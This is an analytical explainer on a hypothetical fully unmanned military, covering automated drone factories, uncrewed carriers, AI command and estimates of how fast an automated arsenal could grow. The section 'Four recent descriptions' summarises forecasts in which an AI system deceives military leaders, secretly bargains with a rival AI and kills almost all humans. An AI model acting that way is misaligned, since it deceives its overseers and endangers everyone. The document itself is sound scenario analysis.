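# War Without Human Personnel: Automated Drone Factories, Unmanned Carriers and AI Command

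## What the scenario is and who has described it

A fully unmanned force is a hypothetical military that sends no people to the fighting. Automated factories build its drones, ships without crews carry them, the drones attack in coordinated groups without pilots, and one artificial intelligence (AI) system directs all of it. As of December 2026, no country has such a force. Several of its parts exist in some form, usually with many people still involved, and others exist only in forecasts and stories.

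The parts form a cycle. Suppose the enemy learns to jam the radio on one type of drone, and half the drones launched that day fall into the sea. The AI system analyses the losses, sends the next group by another route, and has the factory build the next batch with a different radio or none. The ships load that batch and the cycle repeats. Ukraine already runs something like this, with people at most of the steps. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, the technology investor and film-maker Charles Ferguson (2026) writes that drone makers there work directly with frontline units and bring out new products within weeks. The scenario removes the people, which would presumably make the cycle faster.

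An *automated factory* is a plant in which machines do the production work, though it may still employ many people. It is *fully* automated only if nobody has to come in for repairs, supply or the changeover to a new product. Factories can also build the machines for more factories. The *doubling time* is how long an economy or robot population takes to double when it reinvests its output in its own growth. Output matters in war because of *attrition*, which means wearing an enemy down by destroying its forces faster than it can replace them.

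A *drone carrier* is a ship that launches and supports drones, and most of those in service have crews. *Unmanned* (or "uncrewed") means only that nobody is on board; the vehicle may steer itself, or somebody may steer it remotely. An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without further human action once somebody has activated it. An ordinary first-person-view (FPV) drone in the war in Ukraine is unmanned but not autonomous, because a pilot watches its camera through goggles and steers it into the target. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form published in April 2025, describes a version that needs no signal. Spies smuggle these drones to within a few kilometres of a data centre or a military base and release them, and nobody steers them after that. Those drones would be both unmanned and autonomous. A drone that flies only the last stretch alone, towards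 a target its pilot has already picked, would not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon.

A *swarm* is many drones that coordinate with one another. A thousand drones with a thousand pilots make a large attack but no swarm.

The *kill chain* is the series of steps from detecting a target to deciding, attacking and checking the result. A person is *in the loop* if each attack needs that person's approval, *on the loop* if the person can watch and stop it, and *out of the loop* if the person can do neither in time. A supervisor who has a stop button but only half a second to press it is therefore out of the loop, even if officially on the loop. *Escalation* is a rise in the violence, scope or stakes of a conflict, intended or not, and a *flash war* is a conflict that automated systems start or widen faster than people can intervene.

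### The automated battlefield of 1969

In the October 1969 speech *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*, General William Westmoreland, the US Army's chief of staff and former commander of American forces in Vietnam, told supporters of the Army that "no more than 10 years should separate us from the automated battlefield". He expected the Army to keep whole combat areas under round-the-clock surveillance and to use data links, computers and automated fire control to locate, track and target enemy forces almost at once, so that it could destroy anything it found. He was confident that Americans would applaud developments that "replace wherever possible the man with the machine", and pointed out that machines were already saving manpower in factories.

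The army Westmoreland described still had many soldiers. He wanted mobile troops to surround or block the enemy and push them to where firepower would do the most damage, and he wanted computers to help commanders make decisions. In the speech, he used the factory only as a comparison and did not describe machines building the weapons.

He could point to a working system. Since early 1968 the US military had been running Igloo White, a covert operation to find North Vietnamese trucks and soldiers on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply route through Laos. Aircraft dropped sensors that picked up sounds or tremors in the ground. Other aircraft circled overhead and relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand, where IBM computers sorted them and analysts predicted where a convoy would be. Controllers then directed pilots to the spot. Machines did much of the detecting, while people made the decisions,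 carried out the attacks and checked the results. The Air Force bought a relay aircraft, the QU-22B, that was meant to fly by remote control, but never sent it on an operational mission without a pilot.

The Nation's *Automated Warfare Is Nothing New* judges Igloo White largely an expensive failure, costing about a billion dollars a year for five years. The bombs came too long after a sensor's signal, so the operators at times carpet-bombed an area because a single sensor might have gone off. The North Vietnamese learned to fool the devices with recordings of truck ignitions and buckets of urine. That verdict seems fair for the Trail, but the sensors had done better at Khe Sanh, a base that North Vietnamese divisions besieged in early 1968. The Marines there credited the sensors with 40 percent of the intelligence available to the centre that directed their supporting fire. Watching the approaches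 to one base is probably much easier than watching a network of jungle roads, because the attackers have to come to the base.

Senator William Proxmire criticized a different weakness in 1970, objecting that the sensors could not tell soldiers from women and children, according to a scornful article in the Oregon Daily Emerald (1972), a student newspaper. At the hearings that followed, General John Deane more or less conceded the point, saying that an operator could tell only by overhearing voices on a sensor's microphone and working out from the conversation that they belonged to the enemy. When an investigator asked about false alarms, a major replied that the term had been "stricken from the vocabulary" and replaced with "a non targetable activation".

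The same article in the Oregon Daily Emerald mentioned Pentagon funding for an unmanned attack helicopter and for a robot at Stanford that could pick out wooden blocks and kick them over. Although only one side in Vietnam had the electronics, the article also speculated about a war in which both sides had automated battlefields and lost only components, which would be better than the usual kind of war.

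Westmoreland's army had no machine that could reliably recognise what its sensors picked up. Recent descriptions of unmanned war assume that such a machine exists, or at least that it is coming. Ferguson goes furthest and asserts that AI systems are already better than people at identifying targets.

### Four recent descriptions

*AI 2027*, by a team of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has two endings. The unmanned force appears in the ending where the leading American AI company keeps racing against China. Agent-5, the company's AI system, convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the generals put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. Both countries open special economic zones where an AI system plans production. At first the zones rely on large numbers of people to build the factories, with the AI instructing them through smartphones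 and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity. Within a year the zones produce a million robots a month, and soon there are insect-sized drones that can poison infantry and bird-sized drones that hunt the insect-sized ones.

In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese arsenals never fight each other. The two countries' AI systems strike their own bargain behind a public peace agreement. Their joint successor then kills almost everyone with biological weapons and uses drones only to kill the survivors. The scenario is therefore not a source for how two fully unmanned forces would fight.

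Kokotajlo's team meant the story as a forecast. In their summary, reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum by a user named Manuel, they call it their "best guess" and say it draws on trend extrapolations, wargames and expert feedback. A best guess with this many steps can still be improbable as a whole. The team released its next scenario, *Plan A*, in July 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes it as a wish list, so it should not count as a second prediction of the same events.

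*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) contains several short stories in which all or almost all humans die, including one about war between states. Andrew Critch is an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician at Toronto. In the story about states, robots increasingly take over mining, farming, manufacturing and the defence industry, so countries trade less and come to treat one another as expendable. Governments promote drone-on-drone warfare because it saves lives and money. Human operators command the drones remotely at first, but almost all control later passes to AI systems because only they can coordinate tens of millions of drones. Leaders program "red lines" into the fleets in advance, and the automatic responses to small violations escalate into a world war.

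Critch and Tsimerman wrote these stories for people who ask how AI could cause human extinction. They present the stories as possibilities to avoid. A story can show that a path to extinction is coherent, but not how likely it is.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives the largest numbers. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagines a swarm of "millions or billions" of armed drones, with a powerful AI controlling them locally and an even more powerful one coordinating them across the world. He thinks such an army might be unbeatable abroad and could follow every citizen around at home. He devotes only half a sentence to factories, saying that AI research could speed up drone manufacturing, and does not mention ships.

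The passage also assumes that "powerful AI" exists, by which Amodei means a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, running in millions of copies. He writes that nothing in the essay should convey "certainty or even likelihood", and he grants that autonomous weapons have legitimate uses in defending democracies. He is warning mainly about how few people would need to agree before such an army could act.

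Ferguson's text is the only one of the four that includes carriers. He is responding to the American war with Iran in 2026, which he thinks the United States lost because its forces were obsolete. In his view, American airbases and carrier groups could and should have become platforms for tens of thousands of drones, supported by dedicated data centres, real-time research and surge production (the ability to raise output quickly). Drone factories in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea would have added capacity. The United States could then have sent tens of thousands of coordinated drones a day over Iran's coast, depots and launch sites, while "drone walls" of thousands more protected its own forces and Gulf shipping.

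Ferguson makes this proposal in hindsight, and he does not say that the carriers would sail without crews or that the factories would run without workers. The carrier groups he wants to convert have thousands of sailors aboard. His boldest claims about automation are separate predictions that ships, submarines, planes and tanks will soon become AI-controlled drones, and that AI systems will plan and manage battles and eventually whole wars.

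| Text | Parts that are automated | Who commands | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | Planning of factories, and in time most production; drones; intelligence analysis; command. Undersea drones, but no drone carriers | In the race ending, officials on paper and the AI in practice. In the other ending, a committee of company leaders and officials | Forecast, told as a story |
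| Critch and Tsimerman, September 2025 | Much of industry; fleets of tens of millions of drones. No ships | Each state's AI systems, under rules that its leaders fixed beforehand | Illustration |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Millions or billions of drones and their coordination; manufacture only in passing. No ships | A more powerful AI, on behalf of whoever owns it | Warning |
| Ferguson, June 2026 | Drones and targeting. Carriers and factories are in the plan, but he does not make them unmanned | The US military, with AI coordinating the drones | Proposal, with predictions added |

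None of the four puts drones on an uncrewed ship, and only *AI 2027* follows the chain from the factory to the high command in any detail. The fully unmanned force is a composite, so an argument that settles one part can easily be mistaken for one that settles the whole.

Ferguson calls his picture of the Iran war "entirely feasible" because Ukraine, by his figures, makes and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day. That is good evidence that a country can build and fly that many drones. But Ukraine does it from its own soil, with factory workers and a great many pilots. We can infer little from its experience about launching as many from ships an ocean away from the factory.

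His case for removing people has a similar limit. He argues that a crewed weapon has to be large, fairly slow, safe to operate and able to come home, while an uncrewed one can be smaller, faster, cheaper and disposable. This is convincing for an attack drone but only partly true of a carrier, which has to be big enough for its cargo with or without sailors. It hardly applies to a factory, where the reason to automate is to raise output, and whether machines do that is a separate question.

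Sceptics overreach in the same way. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that Western nations are too confident that unmanned systems, rather than masses of people, will govern future wars, and attributes that confidence to cultural bias. If correct, this argument seriously weakens the idea that machines alone could settle a major war, but it doesn't establish whether an unmanned ship can cross the Pacific or a swarm can overwhelm a destroyer. Igloo White's troubles are likewise evidence about sensors and delays around 1970, not about how fast a factory can make drones.

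Judging the parts one at a time is also a problem because each depends on the others. A swarm that loses thousands of drones a day depends on the ships that bring replacements. A factory that doubles its output every year adds little at the front if a technician has to fly out whenever a ship's engine fails.

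## Building drones without factory workers

The factory is the part of the scenario with the most evidence, because armies already buy attack drones by the million and a few companies use robots for some of the work. Two products show most of what is involved. The small FPV drone costs a few hundred dollars and has four electric motors, a camera and an explosive charge, which it flies into a vehicle or trench. The long-range attack drone is a small pilotless aeroplane that flies hundreds of kilometres and crashes into its target. Many are modelled on Iran's Shahed, including SpektreWorks' American copy, LUCAS (Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System), which US forces used in the 2026 war with Iran. The Pentagon now plans to mass-produce LUCAS, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026).

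### From raw material to delivery

Practice varies a lot between a workshop with ten people and a large plant, but the usual division of labour is roughly this:

| Step | What machines usually do | What people usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Refine metals; make plastics and carbon fibre | Mine, drive, supervise, repair |
| Airframe | Cut flat frames, print plastic parts, form metal in a few plants | Load, clean and finish parts; lay composite sheets into moulds for larger aircraft |
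| Motors and engines | Wind coils, cut metal parts | Fit and check parts, especially in piston engines |
| Batteries | Make the cells, almost from start to finish | Join cells into packs in smaller workshops |
| Electronics | Place and solder components on circuit boards | Load components, deal with rejects, connect cables |
| Explosive payload | Fill charges behind blast walls in modern plants | Inspect, move and fit the charges |
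| Final assembly | A few repetitive operations | Most of the work |
| Testing | Check boards and motors automatically | Test the finished drone and find faults |
| Delivery | Track stock | Load, drive, unpack, and often modify the drone near the front |

Machines do best with rigid parts that arrive in the same position every time, such as circuit boards. Cables are among the hardest parts for them to handle, because a cable bends differently each time it is picked up and must then be routed around a corner into a small socket. Car factories have used robots for half a century, but people still install most of the wiring. A small drone is largely motors, boards and the wires between them, which probably explains why people do most of its final assembly.

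A long-range drone has a larger body, a fuel system and usually a piston engine, so each one takes more work to build than an FPV drone. Soldiers often attach the explosive charge to an FPV drone shortly before it flies, while specialists fit a long-range drone's warhead inside the body earlier.

### Robots that make airframes

In November 2026 the US military gave Machina Labs, a Californian robotics company, a $9 million contract to prove that it can build LUCAS drones with robots at remote locations (Altman, *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*, 2026). Machina's job is limited to developing and qualifying a metal airframe for a LUCAS-class drone (Singsit, *Machina to develop airframe for US Military's LUCAS-class drones*, 2026), so other suppliers must provide the engine, guidance and warhead.

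Machina's robots follow a digital design to press sheet metal into shape, so the company doesn't need a separate mould or die for each part. *USA będą produkować drony w ciężarówkach jeżdżących po drogach*, an article on the Polish technology site GeekWeek, gives the most detailed figures. Each "Edge Factory" travels in standard containers and, once assembled, has two robot arms, covers about six by eleven metres and weighs more than 50 tonnes. It should produce one airframe every two to five days, depending on size. Machina will start with two of these factories in the continental United States and hopes to put later ones nearer to the fighting, for example in Kuwait. So far it has built and tested a half-scale model at Edwards Air Force Base.

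At that pace, a cell that never stopped would make between 73 and about 180 airframes a year. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in August 2026 that Ukraine was averaging 300 long-range drones a day and wanted 1,000. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) treats this as a production figure. Zelensky's words could also refer to launches, though, and a French analyst had counted an average of 237 launches a day in April. Matching 300 a day would take 600 to 1,500 of Machina's cells, and 600 cells would weigh 30,000 tonnes.

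GeekWeek puts the cost of an airframe at $15,000 to $40,000. The US military says a complete LUCAS costs about $35,000, so either the estimate covers more than the airframe or the robots don't make the airframe cheaper. Flexibility is a better argument for the cells. Engineers enter the range and payload they want, AI agents generate dozens of designs, simulations test them, and the same two robot arms can make whichever design is chosen. Machina chose metal over composites partly because metal suits full automation.

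The robots' share of the work is less clear. Machina Labs' *Machina Factory Capabilities Overview* (2026) lists forming, scanning, trimming, drilling, joining and assembly as parts of a single production system. But Mobility Engineering Technology's *How Machina Labs is Reshaping Defense Manufacturing with AI-Driven 7-Axis Robotics* shows a ring-shaped tank made by the company, whose panels were formed by robots and then welded by hand. The drone may need less welding. According to the same article, Machina has raised $124 million, enough for a plant with up to 50 cells. If all 50 made LUCAS airframes at the expected pace, they would produce between 3,650 and about 9,100 a year, a useful number but well short of Ukraine's output.

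Robotic forming is already useful for making one-off parts. *An Air Force robot made the C-17 part no vendor would* (Scanlon, August 2026) reports that a US Air Force robot made a part for a damaged C-17 transport aircraft that no supplier was willing to make. The method suits single parts very well because it needs no mould, but a mould is probably worth its price for making a hundred thousand identical parts.

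### Printing drones at sea

The closest thing to a drone factory on a ship is xCell, a workshop in a container. In the summer of 2026, Firestorm Labs put it aboard USS Essex, an American amphibious assault ship, for a voyage towards Hawaii. xCell printed more than 1,000 parts on board, and service members assembled 12 Squall FPV drones while the ship was in waves of up to 12 feet, according to TechRadar's *3D-printed drones built on a US Navy ship for the first time*. The Navy then flew them as enemy drones in a counter-drone exercise.

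Some of the 1,000 parts were test pieces and repair parts for the ship. The printed parts of a drone are mostly its frame and housings, and the motors, batteries and circuit boards were presumably brought aboard ready-made. So the trial shows that a ship can print some bulky parts instead of having them delivered, and that people can assemble drones in rough weather. An unmanned ship would have nobody to assemble them. TechRadar points out that the trial also does not show whether the equipment could keep up production over a long deployment.

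Printing works on a larger scale too. Haddy, a Florida company that began by printing furniture, has eight large robotic printers, seven of them on rails so that they can make very long parts in one piece. It took a carbon-fibre-reinforced hull for the drone-boat company HavocAI from design to sea trial in nine days, as TechRadar's *From furniture to warships* reported in August 2026. Haddy has since printed another boat for a customer it won't name. That is quick for a new hull, and the scenario's factory needs to redesign its products quickly. But a hull is about the easiest part of a boat to automate, because it is large and rigid and has few parts. The engine, wiring and control system still have to be installed, and nobody has yet shown how long a printed hull lasts compared with an ordinary one.

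### Ukraine makes millions, mostly by hand

Ukraine made nearly five million drones in 2025, according to Vision of Humanity, the website of the Institute for Economics and Peace. That is about 13,700 a day, within the range Ferguson gives. In July 2026 Zelensky said the country was making ten million a year and could reach 20 million with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026).

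The headline of *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) contains a third figure that needs correcting. The ministry said that deliveries to its procurement agency had grown to almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025, which is a rise of about 270 percent. This excludes drones bought by charities and military units, so it does not measure total production. The agency's contracts had grown even more, to 5.5 times the earlier level. Zelensky's figure implies that total output has roughly doubled, which seems the safer reading, although he is asking other countries to pay for more.

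The work is spread over many sites, from company factories to workshops inside combat units, which makes it harder for Russia to stop. People at benches fit motors to frames, solder connections, plug in cameras and test the result. The larger companies add machines where volume justifies them. *Inside the Ukrainian drone factories prototyping the free world's next arsenal* (Higgins, 2026) describes a visit to General Cherry, one of whose factories can make roughly 100,000 drones a month. Higgins is an enthusiast who invests in defence companies, and the figure is for capacity, so actual output may be lower. If it is right, the factory could make about 300,000 drones in three months, which he says is as many as the entire United States makes in a year.

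The Pentagon is trying to catch up. In December 2025 it asked whether industry could make about 300,000 drones quickly and cheaply (Lopez, 2025, *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*). By October 2026 the Army had opened its depots to making drone parts (Aviation Week, *U.S. Army Opens Depots To Drone Part Production To Fill Massive Demand*). American factories installed 32,200 industrial robots in 2024, and Ukraine has never used many, so a shortage of robots can't explain the American lag. A lack of large and steady orders, experience and cheap labour probably explains more of it.

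### Anduril's two Arsenals

Anduril, an American maker of drones and military software, has the most ambitious plans for new factories. When it announced its Arsenal-1 plant in Ohio in January 2025, it promised tens of thousands of military systems a year and about 4,000 jobs. The state's development corporation, JobsOhio, gave it a $310 million grant.

The plant finished its first Fury in July 2026 (Shillcock, *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line*, 2026). The Fury, or YFQ-44A, is a semi-autonomous jet for a US Air Force programme to fly drones alongside crewed fighters (Stassis, *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program*, 2026). It is far larger and more complicated than an FPV drone or a LUCAS, so one finished jet is little evidence of how fast the plant could make cheap drones. By October the plant employed more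 than 300 people and Anduril was still hiring (J News Network, *Anduril’s Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees*, 2026). The plant is at an early stage, and Anduril plans to employ many more workers there.

Arsenal-2, a shipyard that Anduril and the White House announced in October 2026, will build parts for crewed attack submarines, not drones. The Navy and Anduril will spend $6.6 billion on the yard, which is near Baltimore and should open in 2030. The White House expects 13,000 direct and indirect jobs. Anduril calls the yard "software-defined", but it will still rely on welders, pipefitters and electricians. The software will give them instructions, track materials and help new workers learn faster. *White House, Anduril announce plans for new ‘software-defined’ shipyard* (Harper, 2026) quotes the company's president, Chris Brose, on taking complex jobs done by very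 skilled people and "breaking them up into a larger number of simpler tasks" for a larger workforce.

For now, the American company most associated with autonomous weapons is using software to employ more people. That may change, because simple, well-described tasks are also the easiest to automate, and a system that records every step of production would help engineers do so.

### What China's dark factories do

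A *dark factory* is a plant that can run with the lights off because no people work on the production line. The best-known Chinese example is Xiaomi's phone plant in Beijing's Changping district, which opened in 2024. Xiaomi says it runs around the clock and can make about ten million phones a year. Technicians still maintain the machines, and people plan the work, manage supplies and prepare the line for new models, so by the definitions used here the plant is highly automated but not fully automated.

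Zelensky's figure for Ukrainian drones is also ten million a year, but the comparison with Xiaomi is limited. Xiaomi buys the screens, chips and many other parts from suppliers that employ their own workers. It also makes only a few models and can keep each one unchanged for months, whereas Ukraine's drones come in a great many designs that their makers keep changing. A dark factory could certainly make one kind of FPV drone in enormous numbers, as long as the army kept wanting that kind.

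China would be better placed than any other country to build drones without factory workers. Its factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, about nine times as many as American factories, according to Vision of Humanity, which draws on a Royal United Services Institute article by the former Airbus manager Andreas Urbanski. Chinese companies also make most of the world's civilian drones, which use much the same motors, batteries and sensors as small military drones. China doesn't publish how many attack drones it makes or how many people make them, and there seems to be no public evidence of a fully automated factory that produces armed drones.

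### Where the labour is

A rough, illustrative calculation shows how much labor automating final assembly could save. If five million drones each needed two hours of final assembly, the work would take ten million hours, or about 5,000 full-time workers each working 2,000 hours a year. Ten million drones would take about 10,000 workers. General Cherry's factory would employ about 1,200 assemblers if it ran at full capacity and also needed two hours per drone.

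These are small numbers for a country at war. Ukraine has several hundred thousand soldiers, and automating all drone assembly would free about one person for every hundred or so of them. Even if each drone takes six hours to assemble, the conclusion doesn't change much. Saving labour is a weak reason to automate assembly, though it might still be worth doing because machines can work all night and don't need months of recruitment.

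Making a drone's parts probably takes more labour than assembling them. Suppose an FPV drone costs $500 and takes two hours to assemble at $8 an hour. Assembly then costs $16, which leaves $484 for parts, overheads and profit. If a quarter of that $484 goes to wages, also at $8 an hour, the drone requires about 15 hours of work elsewhere. If only a twentieth does, it requires about three. Assembly would take more labour only if wages made up less than about 3 percent of the $484, which seems unlikely once we count miners, lorry drivers and the people who build and repair the machines.

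The calculation would differ for LUCAS, because a much larger share of the labour goes into its airframe, which people lay up by hand. That helps explain why Machina started there. For the small drone, a factory with no workers would mostly move the dependence on people up the supply chain, to companies that the army doesn't own and that may be abroad.

### Where automation breaks

Repair is the most obvious gap. According to Vision of Humanity, Stanford University's AI Index found that AI-powered robots still fail nine in ten everyday tasks. Factory robots do much better because engineers arrange everything around them, but a breakdown disrupts that arrangement. If a part falls under a conveyor or a worn gripper starts dropping every twentieth screw, somebody has to notice, reach in and improvise, which is more like an everyday task than normal production. A large plant can keep a few technicians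 for this. A container in Kuwait might need its own technician, and the scenario's robots that build more factories would need to do the repairs themselves.

Design changes are harder to plan for. Higgins describes Ukrainian engineers changing their drones' radio frequencies to avoid Russian jamming, then turning to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. Makers are now developing fibre-optic links of nearly 50 kilometres. Each new capability brings a countermeasure within weeks. A change of frequency may need only a new radio module, but a spool of cable adds weight, takes up space and changes how the drone flies, so it affects the frame, motors, battery and tests. Workers who assemble drones by hand can switch to a new design after a morning's instruction. An automated line needs new programs, which AI systems can increasingly write, and also new grippers, fixtures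 and stocks of parts, which someone has to make and deliver.

Robotic forming and printing make it easy to change the shape of an airframe, but they help less here than their speed suggests because the changes Higgins describes are mainly to radios and cables.

An automated factory may still need parts from abroad. China makes 90 to 98 percent of the permanent magnets in drone motors and actuators, according to Vision of Humanity, and it has tightened its export controls on rare earths since 2025. Building ten million small drones a year takes 40 million motors. A common type of motor has 14 magnets, so the factory would need 560 million magnets a year, and automating assembly can't make up for a shortage. But if the magnets in each motor weigh five grams, a year's supply weighs only 200 tonnes, and a government could store several years' worth in a warehouse. The dependence is therefore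 most dangerous for a country that hasn't prepared, or whose factory is growing too fast for any stockpile to last.

Battery cells are harder to store because they are bulky and lose capacity with age, and most of them also come from China. Chips are small and keep well. Russia has fitted American-designed Nvidia chips into its V2U attack drones despite US export controls, so a determined buyer can get some. Getting a steady supply of ten million a year that way would be much harder, although the simplest drones can use cheap chips that many companies make.

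The danger of explosives is a strong reason to remove people from the factory, but also a reason to keep some. Modern ammunition plants already put the riskiest steps behind blast walls and run them remotely. Fitting charges to drones is harder to automate safely when the charge, the fuse and the drone all come from different suppliers and keep changing. A dropped motor needn't stop the line, but if a robot jams a live warhead into a badly fitting airframe, work stops until someone trained in explosives has gone in to look.

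## How fast an automated arsenal could grow

Automating the whole supply chain, from mining to shipping, might change a war because the number of workers limits how far a country can expand its production. Freeing 10,000 drone assemblers alone would have little effect. A government that wants twice as many drone factories has to find roughly twice as many workers for them and their suppliers, and most of those workers already have other jobs. If robots did all the work, factories could make the robots too. The country could then use its output to build more factories and robots, and growth would compound.

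If output doubles every T years, then after t years:

output = starting output × 2^(t/T)

Economists usually give a growth rate, g, rather than a doubling time, T. The formula T = 0.69/g converts one into the other (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). An arsenal that made 10,000 drones a year would need ten doublings to reach ten million a year, which is Zelensky's figure for Ukraine today. That takes ten years if T is one year and 40 years if T is four, so most of the argument is about the doubling time.

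### Binder's estimate

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimates T from government statistics in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, but no other new technology. He argues that AGI could also operate robots. In August 2026, he thought existing systems were not close to AGI.

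It uses input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and his 1945 projection of American steel demand in 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could mobilise for a war with the Soviet Union. The American tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the buildings and machines each industry owns.

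An economy with a single industry is enough to show the principle, with invented numbers. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and energy, takes 10 cents to replace worn-out machines, and requires 50 cents' worth of plant. That leaves 40 cents to invest, which buys enough plant for another 80 cents of yearly output:

g = (1 − 0.50 − 0.10) / 0.50 = 0.8 a year

Output then doubles in about ten months. With hundreds of industries, their proportions also matter, because extra steel is useless without machine tools to cut it. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the mix in which all industries grow together at the highest sustainable rate.

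*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, from Binder's technical series, applies this to 398 of the industries in the American data and adds one for robots and one for computing. In the model, a robot costs $30,000 and replaces about four people because it works around the clock. If factories run as hard as they could in a national emergency, g is 0.59 and output doubles every 1.2 years. If they never stop, g is 0.95 and output doubles every nine months. Both estimates allow for construction delays and for mining that needs twice as much equipment as now. Binder expects the true doubling time to lie between them and gives "well under two years" as the safer summary.

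These rates assume that the economy reinvests everything. If it reinvests only half, doubling takes about 20 months. They also assume that the economy already has the right mix of industries, which no economy does. The United States, for example, makes a lot of consumer goods and services but few machine tools. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* simulates the shift to the right mix and finds that energy production takes about four years to double, then about two more to double again. A country that went to war in the first three years would therefore see little of the yearly doubling.

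Output of one weapon can grow much faster than the economy around it. Russia launched about 55,000 attack drones in 2025, around five times as many as the year before, according to Sandboxx's *In 2025 Russia launched five times more drones against Ukraine* (2026). It could hardly have launched that many without a large rise in production or imports. An army can increase output this quickly by taking workers, chips and engines from other uses, until those uses have none left to spare. Binder's simulation has a milder form of this uneven growth, with machinery and metals doubling within months while electricity grows more slowly.

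### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar figure a year earlier in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They expect growth to begin before the robots are ready, with AI systems directing human workers through phones and cameras, much as in the special economic zones of *AI 2027*. They guess that better-instructed workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double it again, for a total of about ten times. This would be a one-time gain, and the estimate seems generous for drones, because assembling them twice as fast requires twice as many motors.

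Next come factories in which robots do everything, including making robots. The world's robot population last took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long it would take with today's machines and unlimited AI labour, starting from this ratio:

T = value of the plant ÷ value that the plant adds each year

In 2022 American manufacturing added $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of physical capital, so T is about two years. If every new machine went straight to work, compounding would cut that to 17 months. Davidson and Hadshar reduce it to a year or less, mainly because factories could run at night and AI managers might make them two to four times as productive. (They print the fraction for T upside down, but their examples show the correct order.)

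They also estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as long and twice as well is worth $240,000 a year, so at a price of $100,000 it pays for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because the owner expects to recover it over many years. If the number of robots is to double every few months, new factories have to pay for themselves in months too. Allowing for this raises the payback time to one to two years, or about one year if AI also takes over the design and management work included in the robot's price.

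Davidson and Hadshar estimate "on the order of a year" in the main text but a few years at the end of the appendix, a large difference in a war. Their agreement with Binder is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the calculation from factory values.

Their last stage is nanotechnology, in which atomic-scale machines build things. They think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Growth speeds up because robots get cheaper as factories make more of them, and they expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot population. If it doubles after every three, and the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take 18 months in total and the three after that take nine months. At that pace, infinitely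 many doublings would fit into six years, so some physical limit must stop the speedup before then. Whether doubling times could fall to days or weeks depends on where that limit is, and the growth rates of fly and rat populations are weak evidence about that.

### What would slow it down

Binder replies that if people must still do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 can move to that task. Production can then grow 20-fold, a little over four doublings, before it runs short of people. This argument works where one person can easily replace another, but less well for specialists such as explosives technicians or the people who maintain the repair robots.

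Build times matter more as growth gets faster, because a half-finished factory produces nothing while the rest of the economy doubles. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* illustrates this with a one-industry economy in which new plant starts working after a delay of L years. If g₀ is the growth rate without any delay:

g = g₀ × e^(−gL)

With g₀ at 0.8, a six-month delay lengthens the doubling time from ten months to 14, and a two-year delay to 22. Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Materials go in gradually, so a year of construction counts as a delay of about six months, the figure Binder uses for buildings.

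In the same instalment, Binder also argues that the estimates are too cautious. An economy without people needs no offices, and one that doubles every year doesn't need machines that last 30 years. By assuming such changes, and the use of some production methods from as far back as 1947 that needed less machinery, Binder gets doubling times of four to eight months. These shorter times rely on much looser assumptions than the original calculation.

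Energy is a harder limit. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* points out that a power system can't grow faster than it can produce the energy to build more of itself. On today's technology, switching the whole economy to solar power cuts its maximum growth rate from 1.15 to 0.48, which means doubling every 17 months instead of every seven. Even that may be optimistic, since Binder agreed with a reader that the four hours of battery storage in an earlier instalment weren't enough. Coal and gas would allow faster growth for a long time, and a government losing a war would probably burn them despite the terrible damage to the climate.

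Running out of minerals is less of a worry. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so it can become much more expensive without slowing the rest much. Copper is the main concern. In an economy ten times as large, miners would dig ore containing about 0.15 percent copper, compared with 0.5 percent today, and would need about 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of copper. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, but aluminium motors are about 1.3 times as heavy, which matters much more in a drone than in a factory.

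A bigger problem is that input-output tables measure inputs in dollars, so a cheap product with no substitute barely shows up. The magnets in drone motors are one example, and the advanced chips needed by the AI systems controlling the robots may be another. When readers suggested that chip plants would be the bottleneck, Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital and that a larger industry can make up for long lead times, but conceded that the model might obscure the problem by grouping chips into a broader sector. Binder's transition model also assumes that existing trade continues, which a country at war with its magnet supplier can't count on.

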